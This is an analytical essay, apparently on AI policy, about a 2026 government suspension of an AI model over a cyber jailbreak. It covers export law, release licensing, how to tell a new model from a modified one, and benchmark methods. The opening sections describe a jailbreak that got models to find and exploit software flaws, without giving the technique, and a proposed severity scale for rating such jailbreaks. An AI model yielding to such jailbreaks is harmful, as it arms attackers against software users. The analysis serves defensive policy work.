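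Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Attackers who lost Fable 5 could immediately get the same help from another model, while defenders lost a model they also used for all their other work. If Fable 5 had been able to find flaws that no other available model could, the suspension would have deprived attackers of that ability.

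However, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, which may be less than a determined attacker could get with the same trick. To find the limit, a tester would have to use the trick on flaws that weaker models miss. The security expert Alex Stamos gave some reassurance in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole core of the Linux operating system and ask for all its bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He said only the Mythos models could turn such findings into complete attacks without human help.

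The government had its own evidence. Officials took Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). If the NSA got more out of Fable 5 than Amazon did, Anthropic's comparison would not address that result. On 12 June, however, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

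Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, alleged that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quoted him accusing the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

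The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of those was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. If officials were worried about who had access to Mythos, evidence that the jailbreak was harmless would not have resolved that concern.

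Most of the outside experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. In an open letter organised by Stamos, about 100 security professionals argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good. Moussouris went further and wrote that Amazon's technique "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She was partly right, because the classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also caused the extra blocks in ordinary coding.

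Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first fixes, unless the safeguards were good in general but failed to stop this jailbreak. A published CAISI report could have resolved the conflict. On the public evidence, the experts have the better argument about the jailbreak itself, and the government's stronger concerns rest on findings it has not released.

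### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on export law, which was an odd fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere. It did not say which military intelligence uses the models enabled.

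Under the same regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not the weights or the code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might reply that users can copy a model by training another one on its answers. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program too, yet showing a foreigner the program doesn't count as this kind of export under the regulations.

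A lawsuit making these arguments was filed on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's letter. It had planned to offer the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with about 20 approved customers and shared their names with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and promised to make the model generally available as fast as the company could. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration.

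The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so the request delayed OpenAI by about 12 days. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI has not said that it feared the same treatment, and it was already discussing its plans with the government. But it postponed a launch it wanted and waited for permission. A company would do much the same under a licensing law, though the law would normally specify the test it had to pass and how long the government could take to decide.

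### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The June dispute was partly about how severe the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no shared way to rate it. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
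| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or methods |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Already public |

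The sum of the scores determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the sum understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

If a jailbreak scores zero on the first axis, capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. The technique Amazon reported takes three words, which newspapers have printed, so it would probably score high for ease and get full marks for discoverability. But if Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 can do the same work, the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. Whoever decides what counts as an existing tool therefore has a lot of influence over the rating. The scale favours Anthropic's side, which is unsurprising because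 Anthropic had just lost its best product for more than two weeks while arguing this point. Amazon is also helping to write the scale.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so if a jailbroken model had found it then, the rating would have been severe. The same finding would be rated zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

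### Whether a rising baseline can justify a restriction

Log4Shell is an easy case because the higher baseline reflects better defenses. People know about the flaw, scanners find it and a fix exists, so a model that rediscovers it is less dangerous than it would have been in 2021. But a baseline can also rise because a rival has released a model that finds flaws nobody has fixed. The capability gain from the next jailbreak then falls by just as much, even though attackers are better equipped than before.

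The least cautious developer can set the standard for the others, because once one company sells an ability without restrictions, anyone else's restrictions on it prevent little harm. Small increases also add up, as they did with GPT-2. If ten successive releases each made attackers 10% more productive, attackers would end up about 2.6 times as productive.

It also matters which models a jailbroken model is compared with. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 run on their developers' computers, so the developers could start blocking the same request at any time. A model with published weights is a firmer baseline because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. If only hosted models can match the jailbroken model, restricting all of them together might still limit access to the capability.

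A moving baseline can justify restricting a model that is clearly ahead, for as long as it stays ahead. It is the right measure for deciding whether to pull one product while its competitors stay on sale, as the government did in June. Measuring how dangerous models have become overall requires a fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's framework, where the test is whether people could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. If the danger measured that way were too great, the remedy would have to cover every developer, and no company can impose that on its competitors.

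### Proposals for a legal power to block or delay a model

A government could restrict a release, and several groups want Congress to provide that power. In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments under a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has also offered to let the government test models that advance the frontier earlier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, including one with published weights. The government would have to disclose any restriction, which courts could review and Congress might be able to overturn.

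The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that the work belongs where people can see and question it, not inside the national security apparatus. The Center for American Progress considers this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address the problem. The classified tests could also be useful to a later law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark able to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

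A licensing system would probably not survive a court challenge without a new law. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one by executive order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. Even a statute might conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A law that set clear criteria and provided quick access to a judge would be more likely to survive a challenge than a private letter.

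Since the June suspension, the hardest objection to dismiss is that governments could abuse the power to limit releases for political ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that later administrations will use a well-intentioned checkpoint as a political tool. Before the suspension, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that nobody could easily tell whether the June decision was motivated by safety or by the administration's dislike of the company. Court review would help only if judges could see the evidence, and the government's main tests are classified.

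The James Madison Institute would rather keep the system voluntary, with developers giving CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. That would need no new law and would catch many problems early. It would not help if a developer refused to wait, or if a serious fault appeared after launch.

Critics also fear that delays would let Chinese developers take the market. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care about export rules and that slowing the technology would leave the United States behind. A 12-day delay is unlikely to determine which country leads, but a standard that no model can meet might. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. A workable law would have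 to specify how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough. It would also do little to restrain a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights.

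## Telling a new model from a modified or larger one

Release rules mostly apply to new models, so someone has to decide which models are new. A new name alone is little reason to retest a model. But if a developer keeps the name and trains the model until it can break into a power grid, the earlier tests no longer show what the model can do.

### Three questions that announcements run together

Developers build a language model in two main stages. First, in pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to predict text from an enormous collection. They then train the base model further, largely through reinforcement learning, to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Later, they may resume pretraining an old base model, or change only the instructions and filters around a finished model.

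An announcement of a "new" model may therefore be answering any of these questions:

- Did the developer run pretraining again from the start?
- Did it take a known recipe and enlarge it, with more parameters, data or computing power?
- Can the model do materially more than earlier ones?

It helps to call a model "new" only if it comes from a fresh pretraining run, and "modified" if somebody made it by training an existing model further. A modification is substantial if the results of safety tests on the earlier version no longer apply to the modified one. "Materially more capable" means little without a stated task and comparison. For example, Mythos Preview was materially better than Claude Opus 4.6 at turning Firefox flaws into working exploits.

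A model's origin does not settle what it can do:

| | Materially more capable | Not materially more capable |
|---|---|---|
| **New pretraining run** | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, compared with the 355-million version | GPT-4.5, compared with the older o1 |
| **Existing model trained further** | o1, apparently, compared with GPT-4o | GPT-5.5-Cyber, compared with GPT-5.5 |

The GPT-2 models used the same recipe at different sizes. Enlarging the 355-million-parameter version to 774 million raised readers' credibility ratings by 0.65 points, while the next enlargement added only 0.19. Scaling up a known recipe can therefore make a model materially better, but it doesn't always.

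The evidence on o1 and GPT-4.5, two OpenAI models, comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses and argued that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. If so, a new pretraining run is the main event to watch for. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

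That omission matters. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) compares Kaplan's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single ability score estimated from many benchmarks. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but its score of 137 is above GPT-4o's and below o1's, so whether it counts as materially more capable depends on which of them it is compared with.

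Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Equal losses suggest that the three share a base model but do not prove it, since separate runs could end at the same value. A lower loss does not prove a fresh run either, because the developer may have resumed pretraining on the old base.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that losses are also hard to compare between companies, which use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. Kaplan warns that a developer facing a limit on loss could make the figure look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing how training winds down without harming the finished product.

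Names are even weaker evidence that a model is new, since Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model under two names. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both have a loss of 0.250, which is consistent with all three names sharing one base model, but Anthropic has not published enough to establish that.

### What current rules count as new

Four current texts use four different tests.

| Text | What triggers it | What it would catch | What it could miss |
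|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Public deployment of a model Anthropic finds "significantly more capable" than those in its latest risk report | A large gain from any kind of training | Gains that Anthropic judges too small, and access it does not consider public |
| Anthropic's promise of early government access | A model that would "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security | A modified model that becomes much better at hacking | A dangerous model that only catches up with a competitor |
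| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of one | A very large training run, even if it adds little ability | A strong model that took less computing power |
| The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models | Another company modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute | Expensive retraining by another company | A cheap change with large effects |

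Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes the analysis in its latest risk report. The requirement is based directly on capability, so it would cover a modified model like o1. The comparison is with everything in the last report, so several small improvements can add up to a significant one. But each new report resets the comparison, and Anthropic decides what is significant.

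Anthropic promised early access on 30 June 2026, when the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. It said that before broadly releasing a model that advances the frontier, it would give officials the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests. It did not say whether a model has to advance on every company's models or only on Anthropic's own earlier ones. If Anthropic were in second place, it could double its model's hacking ability without triggering the promise under the first reading, but the second would cover that jump.

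SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model below that threshold is exempt from this requirement, however capable it is and however much the developer has changed it.

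The European guidelines, published in July 2025, treat everything the original developer does after starting the main pretraining run as part of the same model. Three Sonnets built on one base would therefore be one model, despite the rise of more than 10 points. This leaves a smaller gap than it seems, because the developer's legal duties last for the model's whole life and don't restart with each version.

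For other companies, the guidelines use the one-third rule. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and few companies would use that many. Removing a model's safeguards with a little further training would use a tiny fraction of that, yet could make the model far more dangerous.

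Anthropic used to rely on compute too. Its 2023 policy required it to test its models again after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning the computing power that an older training method would have needed to get the same result. If a developer doubled the number of operations and also made each one twice as useful, effective compute would rise fourfold. In 2024, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on its earlier models but fell short of a fourfold increase in effective compute.

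A multiplier based on pretraining loss would have missed the two Sonnets that followed, since their pretraining loss did not change. The 2023 policy partly addressed this by also requiring new tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic lengthened that interval to six months in October 2024 and has since replaced the multiplier with the broader wording about capability.

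### The dispute over Mythos Preview

The argument over Mythos Preview was about when the policy required Anthropic to publish its discussion of the risks. Nobody seriously doubted that the model was more capable than Anthropic's earlier ones.

Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. Some partners also had it, apparently for several weeks, before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Anthropic published the risk discussion that same day, and the system card suggests that Anthropic considered the "significantly more capable" clause relevant to that release.

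Critics replied that Anthropic had published weeks late, because if giving the model to selected organisations counted as a public deployment in April, giving it to the launch partners earlier must have counted too. Those partners included companies whose software runs much of the internet, so a misaligned model could have done a lot of damage there.

The most natural defence is that "publicly" means ordinary members of the public can use the model. Neither group of partners would then count, and Anthropic would have published earlier than this clause required. But the policy would then have no deadline for a model that outsiders are using and the public can't buy, which is an odd gap given that Anthropic was about to run a restricted release when it wrote the policy. California's law covers this case better because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except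 when access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

A separate clause in version 3.0 of the policy gave Anthropic 30 days to publish if it determined that a model used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Counting from 24 February, the deadline would have been 25 March, 13 days before Anthropic published. Anthropic assessed the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. A reader can plausibly call that increase significant, or say that a very low risk is not significant however much it has increased.

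The wording also gave Anthropic no deadline for making the determination. A company could use a model for months before deciding on its risks, and only then would the 30 days start. Version 3.1, published on 2 April, changed the comparison from Anthropic's public models to those covered by an earlier risk report, but the disputed deadline had already passed.

The critics have a good case on the launch partners, because Anthropic seems to have treated one restricted release as public and an earlier one as private. The case isn't proof, since the policy does not define "public". The internal clause is too vague to show whether the critics are right about it. A better rule would require a decision about the model's capability before anyone starts routine work with it, and would list the kinds of access that count as deployment.

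### What training compute can show

Training compute seems to be the most objective evidence of whether a model is an enlarged version of an earlier one. A developer can add up the operations used in training, and a regulator with access to its records can check the total. Outsiders rarely see those records because companies usually keep the total secret for competitive reasons.

Developers sometimes disclose information about a model's training compute or cost. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick, in a correction quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high.

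Those estimates start from a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which can be a fraction of the total. Outsiders can estimate their number from the model's price. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, reasons that the cost of reading a customer's input depends mainly on active parameters. Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.6, so it probably had no more than twice as many active parameters. Developers tend to increase training data in proportion to parameters, so doubling the parameters means about four times the training compute. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5, took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train.

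Small errors grow quickly in this calculation. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov revised his guess for the Opus 4 models after Anthropic's disclosure:

| | Active parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Operations, by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

He cut the number of parameters by less than a third and halved the data per parameter, and the estimate fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. Both sets of assumptions were reasonable before Anthropic made its statement. The new guess does not independently confirm that statement, because he chose it to fit.

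As Nesov points out, the statement covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so Mythos and Fable may still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning, so they weren't lowered by leaving it out.

Even an exact figure for training compute would be a poor guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also get large gains from other methods, such as synthetic data and distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one. Counting only the operations used to train the final model can miss the compute used to train the model it learnt from.

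Compute limits therefore both miss strong models and cover ordinary ones. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss strong models, and said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a limit of 10²⁵ for large developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will pass the EU's existing 10²⁵ line by the end of 2028, and many of those will be ordinary by then.

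McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is unusually efficient. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden others, though the efficiency claim also makes Anthropic look good.

### Price, speed, tokenizer and knowledge cutoff

Customers can observe a few things about a model without its developer's help. Price is the easiest, but companies change prices for many reasons. Mythos 5 cost 60% less per input token than Mythos Preview. A smaller or weaker base model should have had a worse loss, but Anthropic reports the same loss for both. Cheaper hardware, a thinner profit margin or a more efficient way of running the model could all explain the lower price.

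Speed is also an unreliable sign of a model's size. To write each token, the computer has to read the model's active weights from memory, so a larger model is slower if nothing else changes. But developers can speed up a large model by having a small one guess several tokens ahead, then having the large one check those guesses together. Nesov assumes that this triples the speed. A sudden slowdown on launch day may only mean that many people are trying the product.

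The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is better evidence. Customers pay by the token, so they can often infer how a model's tokenizer works from the bill. A tester sends the same odd strings (rare surnames, Thai text, long rows of spaces) to two models and compares the token counts. If the counts differ, the tokenizers probably differ too, which suggests the models were pretrained separately, because a base model learns to predict particular tokens. Matching counts are weak evidence of shared pretraining, because developers reuse tokenizers for years and competitors can adopt a published one.

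A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. Testers can estimate it by switching off web search, asking about minor events from successive months, and noting when the answers become unreliable. A later cutoff shows that the developer trained the model on newer material, but not whether it started a fresh training run or continued an old one. The cutoff is also hard to date exactly, because little has yet been written about the most recent months when the developer collects the data.

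Asking a model for its name is less reliable than any of these. The answer may come from the developer's hidden instructions. The model may also have learnt to give another model's name from text on the web, which includes many conversations with ChatGPT.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

Statistical tests provide stronger evidence than listed prices. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who suspect that a cloud company is not serving the model it advertises. Language models choose words partly at random, so two answers from the same model usually differ. The test therefore compares many answers from each interface.

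1. The tester picks a set of prompts, such as unfinished encyclopedia passages, and uses the same settings on both interfaces.
2. For each prompt, the tester collects about ten answers from interface A and ten from interface B.
3. A program scores the similarity of each pair of answers to the same prompt, by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
4. It averages the scores for pairs within A, pairs within B, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. The test statistic is D = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average of mixed pairs). If both interfaces serve the same model, mixed pairs should be about as similar as the others, and D should be close to zero.
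5. To learn how large D could get by chance, the program shuffles the A and B labels among the answers to each prompt, recalculates D, and repeats this many times.

Suppose answers match at 12% of positions in pairs from A, 14% in pairs from B and 9% in mixed pairs. D is then 0.12 + 0.14 − (2 × 0.09) = 0.08. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least that high, the tester can be fairly confident that the interfaces behave differently.

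Gao and colleagues tried this on altered versions of models they controlled. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. They then tested 31 commercial interfaces advertised as serving Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, and 11 gave different answers from Meta's originals.

A positive result shows that something differs, but the underlying model may be the same. The company may have rounded its weights to save memory, added a watermark to the text, or put instructions in front of every prompt. A negative result doesn't prove that nothing changed, since with a detection rate of 77.4%, the test would miss more than a fifth of changes.

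Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be hard to compare with this test because Opus 4.8 often answers questions about hacking in place of Fable 5, and the test would find a difference on those questions. A tester would need access to both products and would have to use prompts that don't trigger any filter, such as questions about recipes or local history. Most people can't get Mythos 5, so they have to take Anthropic's word that the two are the same. For the public, the test is more useful for monitoring one product over time. Someone who saves a few hundred answers on launch day can check months later whether the developer has changed the model without announcing it.

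### Tracing a model to its source

When a company further trains another firm's model, the model's answers change, so a test for identical behaviour would show that the two versions differ but not that one was built from the other. Researchers have developed other tests for whether two models are related.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies the model behind an unknown product by sending it a few carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. With eight questions, it could tell apart 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. It works best when the model is already among the known ones, so a new model is harder to identify.

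Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model was derived from another. They give both models many prompts and count how often the two produce the same next word. Unrelated models also match fairly often because English is predictable, so the researchers also compare the suspected derivative with a group of unrelated models. If it matches its supposed parent significantly more often than it matches the others, it was probably derived from that parent. Among more than 600 models, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. But the largest of these models had only 4 billion parameters, and all were available to download. It is uncertain how well the test would work on a commercial model that has gone through months of reinforcement learning.

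*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) describes a test based on the order of the training data. A model tends to memorize text from late in its training slightly better than text from the beginning. If a developer shuffled its data at random and recorded the order, an unrelated model's memorization should not follow that order. A clear correlation between the recorded order and how well a product has memorized the text is therefore very strong evidence that the product comes from that particular run. The test comes close to directly showing whether a model was trained anew, but only the developer or somebody it trusts has the record. An auditor with access to the record could check a claim that two products share a base, or that a "new" model came from a fresh run.

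Sometimes the company says that its model is a modified version of another. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776 and announced that it had made the model by further training DeepSeek R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China. It published the weights, so anyone could compare them with DeepSeek's. Perplexity reported that the model's reasoning ability stayed about the same, so the change was mainly in its political answers. The European one-third rule would almost certainly not apply to it, because Perplexity needed very little compute compared with DeepSeek.

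A modification can also produce the ability that customers pay for. AI Daily Brief's *Anthropic Accidentally Revealed Their Most Powerful Model Ever* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights, and that the result beat Claude Opus 4.6 at lower cost. If that is right, safety tests of Kimi K2.5 would be a poor guide to the safety of Composer 2. Under the European guidelines, Cursor would count as the provider of a new model only if its training used more than a third of the compute that went into Kimi K2.5, regardless of how much the model's coding improved.

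## Measuring whether capability has jumped

A model's origin is a poor guide to its abilities, so developers and outsiders measure them directly, usually with benchmarks. But Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years are "saturated in months". For example, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. The model solved every challenge every time, so the results can't show how much more capable it is than its predecessor.

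Researchers get around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single score, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How many benchmarks become one score

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to AI. They give each model m an ability, C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D_b, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α_b. The expected score is:

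score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve flattens near 100% for models whose ability is far above the difficulty and near 0% for models far below it.

Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and both take an easy benchmark and a hard one, each with a slope of 1.

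| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Model with ability 4 | 98% | 73% |
| Gap | 3 points | 23 points |

The capability difference between the models is the same in both columns, but their scores are only 3 points apart on the easy benchmark, compared with 23 on the hard one. If each benchmark had 100 questions, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 2.5 points on the easy one and 7 on the hard one, so a tester could easily mistake the smaller gap for chance, but not the larger one.

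The same formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose again that every slope is 1. Model X scores 50% on an old benchmark of difficulty 0, so its ability is 0. Model Y scores 95% on the same benchmark, so its ability is 3. Y then scores 50% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model Z scores 73% on the new benchmark, which gives it an ability of 4, four units above X. This estimate is most sensitive to Y's 95%, where an error of two points would move Z's ability by 0.4 or 0.5 units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore admits a model to the index only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

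A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles with a slope of 0.21, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. If a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score climbs from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A developer can make the same improvement look large or modest by choosing which of the two to report.

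Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only differences on the scale matter, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 means that a model is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

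The scores also change when new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier edition of the index. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, although neither company had released anything new under those names.

A bigger limitation is that one number can't show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that required understanding images. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. A model that had improved only at hacking could score almost the same on the general index, which is why Epoch AI built a separate index for cyber ability.

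### Turning a score into months ahead

To judge whether a new model is a jump, analysts compare it with the trend before it. They draw a straight line through the best scores over time, measure how far the new model is above the line on its release date, and divide by the line's monthly rise:

months ahead = (model's score − trend on the release date) ÷ monthly rise of the trend

Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer), the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.18 a month. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, scored 161.71. Epoch AI's trend value for that day was 160.13, so the model was 1.58 points above the trend, or about 1.3 months ahead of it.

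That estimate is much less certain than it sounds. The 90% interval for the model's score runs from 158.95 to 164.88, so the model could have been anywhere from a month behind the trend to four months ahead, even if the trend line is exactly right. Epoch AI also included GPT-5.5 Pro when it fitted the line, which pulls the line slightly towards that model's score. The result also depends on the choice of product, since the ordinary GPT-5.5, released the same day, scored 158.67 and was more than a month behind the trend.

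The choice of period matters even more. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to April 2026 gives a score of about 143, which would put GPT-5.5 Pro 35 months ahead of the trend instead of one. It is easy to make a smaller error of this kind when progress has recently changed speed, though nobody would seriously use a trend that so clearly stopped fitting. Epoch AI has placed the change at two different dates. Its earlier analysis found that growth had accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

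A second way to measure progress is by the length of the tasks models can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months for cyber tasks, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. A new model that could complete tasks four times as long as the trend predicted, which is two doublings, would be 16 months ahead at the first rate and about nine months ahead at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI did not know whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

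A model can also be on trend and still be a large improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 in June, only about two weeks ahead of the trend line. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and ARC-AGI's slope, that gain would raise the expected score from 50% to 83%. Distance from the trend helps detect changes in how companies build models. But because a model that is on trend may still be the first one able to break into a bank, a release decision should depend on what the model can do.

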